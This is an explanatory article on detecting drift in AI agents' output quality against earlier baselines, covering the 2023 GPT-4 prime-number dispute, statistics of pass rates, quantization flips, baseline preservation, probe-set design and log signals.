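# Detecting Drift in an AI Agent's Output Quality Against Its Own Earlier Baseline

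## What it means for an agent to get worse than it was

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, settings, tools and memory it uses to do tasks, such as repairing a program or answering a customer's question. Companies sell agents under names that stay the same for months while these parts change. Users sometimes think an agent reasons less well than it did. They may be right, since a new model, a cheaper setting or a fault in the surrounding software can each lower the quality of its work, but they may also be mistaken, because an unchanged agent can succeed at a request one day and fail at it the next. Finding out requires comparing the present agent with the earlier one, which by then is often no longer available, so that only old scores, saved answers or people's memories remain.

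### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Most of the difficulties came up in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4. In May 2023, users began complaining on the company's forum that GPT-4 was struggling with things it had previously done well, and by July some were calling it "lazier" and "dumber". One theory, reported in TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities*, was that OpenAI had swapped in smaller models to save money. Peter Welinder, the company's vice-president for product, denied that OpenAI had made the model worse. He hypothesized that people who use a system more heavily start to notice faults they had missed.

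Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, could rely on more than impressions because OpenAI still offered programmers two dated copies of GPT-4, one from March and one from June. They asked both the same questions, including whether a number such as 17077 is prime. In the first version of the study, which TechTalks covered, GPT-4 got 97.6% of the prime-number questions right in March and 2.4% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the GPT-4 figures as proof that the complaints were true.

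Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with a fixed probability p. Its accuracy is then p on primes and 1 − p on composites (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves). If p fell from 0.976 to 0.024, the model's accuracy on the test would drop exactly as published, even though it could not recognise a prime before or after the change. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, it would score p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 50% whatever p is. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composites, they found roughly this kind of shift. The March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", the June version nearly always answered "composite", and GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction.

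Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revision that October, and GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, a smaller drop than first reported. The June version called roughly 99% of all the numbers composite, so its score is about what it would get by always giving that answer. The March score need not reflect much skill either. The composites were chosen at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composite numbers end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "not prime" to those and "prime" to everything else would get every prime right and two thirds of the composites, or 84% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this shortcut by using only composites with no factor below 30. The March version may not have used the shortcut, since Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound. But because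 the shortcut alone would score 84%, that score is weak evidence that the March version could test for primes, and the drop is therefore weak evidence that the June version had lost that ability.

GPT-4's behavior had still changed. The prompt asked it to think step by step, and in March it did, in answers that averaged 638 characters. In June it answered only yes or no, in about four characters. When Chen and colleagues dropped the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the original gap between the versions came from whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

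Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change of behaviour, meaning what a model does with a given prompt. They distinguish it from capability, which a model may or may not display in response to that prompt. They argue that capability comes from the expensive first stage of training, which companies never repeat, whereas the cheaper fine-tuning that follows regularly alters behaviour. They found no evidence of lost capability in the study, which is almost trivially right for prime numbers, since a model that guesses has little capability to lose. But they grant that both kinds of change can hurt users about equally, because a program built around the old behaviour breaks either way.

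### The terms

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards institute NIST, describes the field's common terminology as still "nascent", so the terms need to be defined before they are used.

The *harness* is the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's), the tools, the handling of context and the default settings. An *agent* is the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word the same way. One of Chen and colleagues' tests shows why the definition includes the harness. They ran GPT-4 inside LangChain, a ready-made harness that let it search Wikipedia, and the share of exactly right answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The harness accepted replies in only one format. In one March case, the model found the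 right answer but put it in the wrong format, so the harness returned an error and the agent failed to answer, even though the model's reasoning was not at fault.

A *baseline* is any record of the earlier agent used for comparison with the present one. Chen and colleagues had an unusually good baseline because they could still run the earlier version. *Drift* is a lasting change in the distribution of an agent's outputs or scores. An agent has a range of possible answers to a request, each with its own probability, so different answers on two days may come from an unchanged distribution. *Quality drift* is drift that makes the outputs better or worse for their purpose.

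Drift can be large even when quality drift is small. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June 2023, but accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, because the June version corrected some old errors while making new ones. Measuring accuracy requires a *grader*, which may be a test suite, a person or another model. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that the grader accepts.

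### Four causes of one complaint

When a user says an agent has got worse, the cause may be chance variation, a change in output style, a lost ability, or harder tasks.

An agent's measured quality can change a good deal by chance alone. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software. Although nothing changed between runs, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature (the control on randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs on the same task often diverge within the first few per cent of the text, and this small difference leads to a different approach to the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026)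 describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and by 0.300 on a single task. There were no repeated runs to show whether either lead would recur.

Chen and colleagues controlled for chance by running each version twice. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%, so chance accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

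When a grader is strict about format, a change in style can look like a loss of skill. On 50 easy exercises from the programming site LeetCode, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which display well on a web page but stop the program from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version passed 70% of the exercises, against 52% for March. The update would have helped someone who copied the programs by hand, but someone whose software ran them automatically would have seen most of them fail.

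To show that an agent has lost an ability, one has to rule out both of these and the effect of the prompt as well. Another of the study's tasks was to count the "happy" numbers in an interval (numbers that reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits). GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June when the prompt asked it to reason in steps, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without that request. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out the arithmetic. To show that it had lost the ability, one would have to try other prompts and get good reasoning from none of them. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) called the general problem prompt sensitivity, meaning that a score may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

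An agent's output may also get worse because its tasks have become harder, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The average difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale between February and August 2025, and in interviews many staff described handing over harder work as their trust grew. The mix of tasks also changes among customers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that repairs to broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated market value of the average session rose by 27%.

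A shift toward harder tasks can lower an agent's pass rate even if the agent has not drifted. If an agent passes 80% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, and hard tasks go from a quarter to half of the total, its overall pass rate drops from 70% to 60%. Success rates can still rise despite such a shift, as they did in the 2026 data for sessions that produced code.

### Which earlier agent

"Worse than it was" leaves open what the agent is being compared with, and three comparisons are in common use.

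Chen and colleagues compared one named version with the next. This is the easiest case to study, because both versions may be available at once and everybody knows that something changed. Model makers expect some losses. OpenAI said in 2023 that most metrics had improved with a new model but that some tasks might get worse, as quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. For that reason, it let customers stay with a dated version.

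Comparing outputs from different dates under the same model name is harder. A model's name may just redirect requests to another model. OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, for example, notes that requests for gpt-5.6 go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. If OpenAI redirected the name to a different model, the customer's code would look the same. The settings and harness behind a name can also change. The customer then doesn't know whether or when anything changed, and needs a baseline from before they suspected a problem. The complaints about Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in 2025 and 2026 were largely about suspected changes under an unchanged name.

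One can also compare a long-running agent with itself earlier in the run. The model and the harness may stay the same while the material the agent works from changes. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents extend their own programs through three to eight stages, each in a fresh environment that keeps only the working files from the stage before. The code became more tangled and more padded over the stages. Better prompts cut the initial tangle by up to 62.3%, but quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. Since only files carry over, the agent's own earlier code is the obvious possible cause, though a program with more features is also harder to extend. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the word drift for this kind of decline over a long run, but its cases are projections, not measurements.

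### Chance error in a pass rate

Suppose an agent passed 60% of its tasks last month and now attempts 50 new tasks from the same pool. If nothing has changed, the expected number of passes is 30, but the count will rarely be exactly 30. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such tests give a pass rate within two standard errors of the true rate, or between 46% and 74% in this example.

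One then needs a rule for when to report a decline. Let the rule be to report one if the agent passes 24 tasks or fewer, a score of 48% or below. A *false alarm* is a report of drift when nothing has changed. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size when it is there. Both follow from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of passes:

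| True pass rate now | Chance that the rule reports a decline |
|---|---|
| 60% (unchanged) | 6% (false alarm) |
| 55% | 20% (power) |
| 50% | 44% (power) |
| 40% | 90% (power) |

The test detects a collapse but misses a ten-point fall more often than not, so an unremarkable score on 50 tasks is poor evidence that an agent has held steady. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A threshold of 20 passes or fewer cuts false alarms to about 0.3%, but the test then detects a fall to a 50% pass rate only about 10% of the time. Adding tasks reduces both errors, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks and is still 2.2 points with 500.

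The formula assumes new tasks each time. Repeating the same tasks makes the error smaller because the choice of tasks no longer adds variation. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues ran repeatedly on the same 500 tasks averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, where the formula would give 2.1. The example also treats last month's 60% as exact. If that figure came from 50 tasks too, it also has a seven-point error.

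## How an earlier version can be kept, and what each record loses

A single pass rate is close to the least informative record of an earlier agent. A team that planned ahead may still have a working copy of the agent, the full text of its outputs, or at least its result on each task. The record limits which questions the team can answer later, because better statistics cannot recover information that was not kept. The table lists the types of record roughly from most to least complete.

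| Record | Questions one can still ask | Questions one can no longer ask |
|---|---|---|
| Old model and harness, still runnable | How would the old agent do on any task, including a new one? | How would it have done on a new task with the servers and websites of its own day? |
| Compressed copy of the old model | Roughly how often would the old agent pass a new kind of task? | Would the original have given this particular answer? |
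| Stored outputs | Does a new grader prefer the old answers? Has the kind of mistake changed? | How would the old agent do on a new task? |
| Score on each task | Which tasks did the agent lose, and which did it gain? | Was the old grader right? Why did an attempt fail? |
| One average | Has the overall pass rate moved? | Do gains on some tasks hide losses on others? |
| Statistical fingerprint | Does the agent write differently now? | Is its work better or worse? |
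| Written summary | Does the agent now fail at something it used to do well? | How often did it use to succeed? |

Stored outputs stay useful after a model is retired. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five OpenAI models each write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets, and compared features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. By January 2024, four of the five models were no longer available. Anyone who has those texts can still measure a feature that nobody thought of at the time, or have a new grader score old and new texts together. But nobody outside OpenAI can find out how the four models would have answered a different prompt.

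A fingerprint is a compact description of how an agent writes, kept in place of the text. It can reveal a change that an average score misses, but it contains no information about quality. A written summary such as "good at refunds, weak on dates" does describe quality, but it has no counts to support it, and it is weaker evidence still if the agent wrote it about itself.

### What a summary erases

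Some of these records can be computed from others. A grader turns outputs into scores, and adding up the scores gives the average. Each step can only lose information about whether the agent has changed. This is the *data-processing inequality*, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state for a broad family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions. Let P be the distribution of everything the old agent might produce on a set of tasks, and Q the same for the new agent. Let X be any summary of that output, with distribution Pˣ under the old agent and Qˣ under the new one. Then, for any measure D in the family,

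D(Pˣ, Qˣ) ≤ D(P, Q).

One member of the family, *total variation* (TV), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For the best possible test between P and Q, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing a real change equals 1 − TV(P, Q). If a summary has the same distribution under both agents, its TV is 0 and the two error probabilities add up to 1, so a test on the summary alone does no better than a coin toss, even if the agents' full outputs differ.

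Suppose an old agent and a new one each pass 60 of the same 100 tasks, but the new agent fails 20 that the old one passed and passes 20 that the old one failed.

| | New agent passes | New agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent passed | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Old agent failed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks in both versions, but the later version fails 20 tasks the earlier one passed and passes 20 it failed, someone who stored only the average sees no change. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on low-precision arithmetic for language models, gives the change in the average as the number of gains minus the number of losses, divided by the number of tasks, which here is (20 − 20)/100 = 0. Someone who stored the score on each task sees that 40 results have changed. If the lost tasks are all database repairs and the gained ones are all web pages, the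 agent has become worse for a customer who uses it for databases.

Two versions of an agent can have the same average score but succeed on different tasks. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with 60% accuracy may both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. If each version succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, the two sets of successes must share at least 20 tasks and may be identical. The later version could therefore fail anywhere from 0 to 40 of the tasks that the earlier one got right.

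If both agents in the example always gave the same result on a given task, their two lists of scores would always differ. The TV between the lists would be 1, so a test could tell the agents apart without error, while the TV between the averages would be 0. But real agents vary from run to run, so one list of scores per version is not enough to show that the agent has changed. For example, an agent might always pass 20 of the tasks and have an even chance of passing each of the other 80. Two runs of this unchanged agent would, on average, produce exactly the table above.

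The remedy is to attempt each task several times and store the number of passes. With five attempts, an agent that has an even chance of passing a task will get all passes or all failures only one time in 16. This makes these uncertain tasks easy to distinguish from those that the old agent reliably passed and the new one reliably fails.

A summary sometimes keeps everything that matters. If every task had the same chance of success, and drift could change only that chance, the count of passes would hold all the relevant information. Raw output can also be hard to test directly. Looking for exact repeats among whole answers can in principle detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no repeats. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that comparing pass-or-fail verdicts may find no difference between two models whose texts differ. The most useful summary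 often keeps more than the verdict but less than the full text, and someone who kept the raw outputs can choose it later.

### Compressed copies and flipped answers

Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, can save space by keeping a compressed copy. *Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 4 or 8 where the original has 16. *Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate the original's answers, and the smaller model should work best on prompts like those it was trained on. Companies also quantize models to serve them more cheaply, and Gao and colleagues warn that they may do so without telling customers. Studies that compare a model before and after quantization therefore help show both how good a baseline a compressed copy would make and how output differs after a change that customers often suspect.

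In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of quantizing a model on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers *flipped* from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a change that average scores miss. Only one method, which kept 8-bit weights, caused few flips. On multi-step school mathematics problems, 12–30% of answers flipped.

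Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a right answer on a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. Compression adds noise, which mostly changes answers with small margins, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

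Suppose such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, and 30 of them become wrong. About 53 of the 400 wrong answers also change, and if a third of those become right, the model gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, the gains and losses were often closer to equal, because a wrong answer that changes becomes right somewhat more than a third of the time.

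*HiFA4* counts only losses, arguing that gains are often borderline errors that noise happened to correct, whereas losses reflect abilities the model reliably had. The margins cast doubt on the claim about losses. If right answers also change mainly where the model was nearly undecided, many losses are borderline too.

Whether flips hurt anyone is harder to establish. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade open-ended conversations on a ten-point scale, and all six compressed versions of Llama 2 70B scored 0.2 to 0.6 points below the original's 7.43. But one compressed version of the 13B model beat its original by 0.35, which they attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also account for much of the 70B result, particularly since all six comparisons use one score for the original. The researchers also read the answers and found more mistakes in the compressed versions, though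 they call this reading subjective. They treat flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not make the work worse.

Newer measurements also show that accuracy can stay level while answers change. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), an 8-bit copy of a small model gave a different answer from the original on 5.0% of questions, although its accuracy was 49.5% and the original's was 49.6%. A copy at about 6 bits had 49.8% accuracy but differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions. The 5.0% and 15.8% include changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues left out of their figures. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points across five models, too little for standard checks to flag any of them.

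In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) changed. This rate was close to the total variation between the two models' predictions, with a median ratio of 1.05. The distance between a copy and its original is therefore a good estimate of how many choices will change, but it doesn't show whether the changes do harm. Two copies of one model, made by deleting weights in different ways, were equally far from the original and had nearly the same rate of changed choices, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8.

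With agents, even the score on each task may not show the damage. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran customer-service agents on simulated telecom and retail tasks. With one model, Gemma-4-31B, the 16-bit agent succeeded in 66.7% of telecom episodes and the 4-bit agent in 65.4%. The 4-bit agent did worse on 33 tasks, better on 26 and the same on 55, a split that chance could easily produce. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls in an episode, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the agents grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Quantization significantly raised errors in only two of ten combinations of model and task type, and in those two the rise was visible only in the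 logs of individual tool calls.

A change in method can be just as hard to see. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 115 contest problems, three times each. An agent built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 27 of the 345 attempts before 4-bit quantization and 25 after it, with 8 losses and 6 gains. It solved 17 of the original 27 without first running its program, but after quantization it ran the program in all 25. The average number of tool calls per problem rose only from 2.26 to 2.29, so that average would not have shown the change either.

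A compressed copy is therefore a limited baseline. It may serve well for an overall pass rate, but a disagreement with the present agent on a single task may come from the compression. The copy can also hide a decline. If someone had kept only the 4-bit Gemma agent and compared the original with it a year later, the unchanged original would seem to have halved its rate of bad tool calls. If the original's rate had in fact risen, but no more than doubled, the comparison would show an improvement or no change. Anyone who plans to rely on a copy should run it beside the original while both are available and record how much their results differ.

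### Running the old agent again

Keeping the original weights and harness avoids these distortions, but running them later may not reproduce the old results. Computers round their sums, so the order in which a server adds numbers affects the last digits, and that order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. These small differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Felicio found that 16-bit rounding left the model's top two tokens with exactly equal scores at a median of 1.16% of steps. At that rate, a 200-token answer contains about two ties, and resolving either one differently can change the rest of the answer.

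When Jang and colleagues repeated a run of 456 episodes, the average score changed by about 1.5 points. They attribute this to the server's arithmetic, but some of the change may have come from the simulated customer, a second language model that chose its words partly at random.

New hardware can change more than the last digits. Jang and colleagues also ran models with weights in FP8, an 8-bit format, on Nvidia A100 chips, which cannot calculate in FP8. The software did the arithmetic at 16 bits instead. A chip that can calculate in FP8 may process the same file differently. When Felicio tried FP8, 10 of 12 runs produced invalid numbers. The output can also depend on which company runs the model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's released weights.

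An agent also depends on things outside its model and harness. If someone ran the Wikipedia-searching agent that Chen and colleagues tested in 2023 now, it would retrieve today's articles instead of the 2023 versions. An old harness may fail on a website that has changed its layout, and a hosted model that graded the answers or simulated the customer may no longer be available.

Running the old and new agents side by side, on the same day and the same servers, removes many of these differences. This shows which agent is better now, but a customer may want to know whether the service has got worse. Suppose the old agent booked tickets on a site that has since changed its checkout page, and only the new agent can use the new page. The new agent will look much better in the comparison, even though customers get tickets about as reliably as they did a year ago. To find out whether the service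 has got worse, you also need scores or outputs saved when the old agent was in use. Repeating some of the old tasks with the old agent then shows how closely a rerun matches its original results.

### When the provider retires a model

Most customers can run an old version only while its provider offers it. Retirement usually ends their access, even if the provider keeps the weights. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

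In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, judged that this went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the transcript with its own analysis of the deployment.

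Anthropic's promise to store model weights keeps it possible to check for drift against an earlier model, but Anthropic controls who can do so, because it did not promise to let outsiders run the stored models. It also did not promise to preserve the harnesses, default settings or server software that customers used with them, so the stored weights are only part of a retired coding agent. The interview and analysis are a written summary, which cannot replace scores on a fixed set of tasks.

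Anthropic has so far made one exception, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website and, on request, to programmers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose this model partly because many users and researchers were attached to it, and made no such commitment for other models.

The general policy was still in place in late 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which by then listed Claude Fable 5.2 as active, acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparative studies. The company hopes to make past models public again at some point. The page also gives tentative retirement dates, which customers can treat as deadlines for collecting their own baselines.

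### What to store at the start

The raw outputs are the first thing to save, because scores and averages can be computed from them later. For an agent, this means the whole log, including every tool call, result and error message as well as the final answer. A file of final answers would not have shown the Gemma agent's bad tool calls. If the agent reads websites, saving copies of the pages it saw makes it possible to tell whether the agent or the pages changed.

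Settings need more detail than people usually write down. Mehboob and colleagues report the temperature, the context length, the full system prompt and a limit of five tool calls per problem. They add that their harness checked the limit only once per turn, and a model could make several calls in a turn, so about 10% of attempts exceeded it. Someone who rebuilt the harness from the words "five tool calls" would allow the agent fewer calls on those problems and might mistake the lower score for drift. Keeping the harness's code avoids this problem.

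The record should also include the model's dated name, if it has one, the version of the harness and, if known, the server software and type of chip. A name that may redirect to another model is not enough. Where the service allows a *seed*, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices, it is worth storing too. Reusing it makes a rerun more likely to match, though rounding differences can still cause two runs with the same seed to produce different outputs.

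Every score should come with the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each, since its chance error depends on both. It should also come with a list of any runs left out. Jang and colleagues excluded up to three episodes from a run because of server faults, which hardly matters among 456 episodes but could matter a good deal among 20.

It is easy to forget to record the grader's version. Dutta and colleagues recorded theirs as GPT-4 v0314. A later score from another version of GPT-4 might differ because the grader had changed. If the old grader is no longer available, a single new grader can score both the old and new outputs, provided someone kept the old outputs.

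## Choosing tasks, signals and graders that register a decline

Even a complete record of the earlier agent helps little if the recorded tasks are so easy that a worse agent would also pass them, or if the grader accepts bad work. A *probe set* is a fixed collection of tasks that a team gives the agent repeatedly, and the choice of tasks determines which declines the team can notice.

### How hard the tasks should be

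Test designers often assume that the chance p of passing a task depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)),

where a is the agent's ability and d is the task's difficulty. Suppose an update lowers a by 0.5. On tasks that the agent used to pass half the time, its pass rate falls from 50% to 37.8%. On tasks that it used to pass 98% of the time, the rate falls only to 96.7%. With 100 tasks of each kind, the standard errors are 5 points and 1.4 points, so the drop is 2.4 standard errors on the hard tasks but only 0.9 on the easy ones, where chance could easily explain it. A probe set on which the agent passes nearly everything is *saturated*, and sets can become saturated quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic notes, models went from 40% to over 80% in a year.

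Easy tasks are better for detecting faults that are equally likely to affect any task. If a harness bug ruins one attempt in ten, the pass rate falls from 98% to 88% on easy tasks, a drop of seven standard errors, but from 50% to 45% on hard tasks, a drop of only one. A probe set therefore needs both kinds of task. A drop mainly on hard tasks suggests weaker reasoning, while a drop at least as large on easy tasks suggests that something has broken. Anthropic similarly recommends a "capability" suite that starts with a low pass rate and a "regression" suite that the agent should pass almost every time.

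Tasks that the agent never passes cannot reveal a decline because their score is already at its minimum. Anthropic adds that, with current models, a task that fails on all of many attempts is usually broken. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, had some tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. An ambiguous task like this can also cause a false report of quality drift if an update changes where the agent usually saves its scripts.

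Customers often care whether an agent succeeds every time, so some teams report the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. An agent that passes 75% of attempts will pass three in a row 42% of the time. If its pass rate falls to 70%, that figure falls to 34%. This drop is larger (8 points instead of 5) but harder to distinguish from chance. With 300 attempts, the 5-point drop is two standard errors. When the same attempts are grouped into 100 sets of three, the 8-point drop is only 1.6 standard errors. Testing for drift on single attempts is therefore better, and teams can still report the stricter figure to customers who need it.

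### Where the tasks come from

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. That is enough early in development, when each change has a large effect, but 50 attempts will miss a ten-point decline more often than not. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* advises teams to turn each production incident into a permanent test, and to run the suite on a schedule and after every change to the agent's configuration.

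This keeps the probe set close to real use, but choosing tasks by their results distorts the baseline. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. The team tries each task three times and keeps the 51 or so that pass every time as a regression suite. The suite's baseline pass rate is then 100%, but the next run will score about 80% even though the agent has not changed. Tasks chosen because the agent failed them will seem to improve for the same reason. The team can avoid both errors by measuring the baseline with fresh attempts instead of the results it used to choose the tasks.

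As real use changes, the task set will match it less well, but replacing old tasks would break the comparison. The team can instead keep running the old tasks and add new ones as a separate group with its own baseline. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, such as requests that do and don't call for a web search. The primes-only test of GPT-4 misled people because it covered only one of these cases.

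### Leaked tasks

If the tasks or their solutions become public, a later model may learn them in training. Suppose an agent used to pass 60 of 100 tasks. Its successor would solve only 50 without having seen any answers, but it has memorized the answers to 20. It will pass those 20 and about half of the other 80, so it will still score about 60, and the ten-point decline won't show.

Models do remember published material in this way. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of research papers whose acceptance or rejection was already public. The model named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. Its predecessor Opus 4.6, acting as a reviewer, accepted all 11 decided papers that it reported recognizing, where Guo expected 5. How much a model remembers can also change between versions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*,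 found that one version of Qwen recognized 12% of a set of research proposals and the next version 29%. Such a leak favours the newer model and so tends to hide a decline.

Tasks kept off the web can still leak into training data, because each run sends them to the company that hosts the model. The team should check whether that company trains on customers' requests, and can also write a few new tasks of the same kind from time to time. If the agent does much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, and the earlier agent did equally well on both, the old ones may have leaked.

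### What a smaller set loses

Running every task several times is expensive. In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues showed in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 selected questions could closely estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its program learns from older models which benchmark scores go together, then estimates a new model's missing scores from a few measured ones. In a test on 27 models, where the program learned only from models released before the one being predicted, the typical error was 9.20 with one measured score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

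Such estimates assume that skills rise and fall together as they did in past models, but a fault may break that pattern. If an update damages only the agent's ability to repair databases, and the shortened set contains no database repairs, the program will infer the score on those tasks from skills that are still intact. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes that new models can differ from old ones as a group, and removes this effect by measuring each new model against the average of the new ones. A team watching a single agent has no group to average, but it can still run a short set every day if it also runs the full set occasionally and after every known update.

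### Signals in the agent's log

A pass rate records only whether each attempt succeeded. Other measures in the logs, such as the number of turns, tool calls and tokens, may change sooner. Suppose an agent writes an average of 2,000 tokens of reasoning per task, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Over 50 tasks, the standard error of the mean is 141 tokens, so a 20% drop, to 1,600 tokens, is 2.8 standard errors. On the same 50 tasks, a drop in the pass rate from 60% to 50% is only 1.4 standard errors.

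These *process signals* need no grader, but each has innocent explanations too.

| Change in the log | How it could reflect a decline | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | The agent checks less of its work | The model needs fewer steps to reach the same answer |
| Fewer files read per edit | The agent changes code it has not looked at | A new search tool finds the relevant lines directly |
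| More interruptions by users | Users see the agent going wrong | Users have harder tasks, or a new button makes interrupting easier |
| A word becomes more common | Training has changed the model's habits | Users are asking about different subjects |

A user's analysis of Claude Code logs relied on counts of this kind. Collecting them on a fixed probe set rules out changes in users or their tasks as explanations, though interruptions occur only in real use. The old logs can also show whether a signal is related to quality. If the earlier agent failed more often when it read few files, a fall in reading is concerning. That check should compare attempts at the same task. Hard tasks need more reading, and the agent also fails them more often, so a comparison across tasks could make reading look harmful.

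### OpenAI's goblins

Counting words uncovered a strange drift in ChatGPT's output. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the company to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word can still be rare after such a rise, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

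The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

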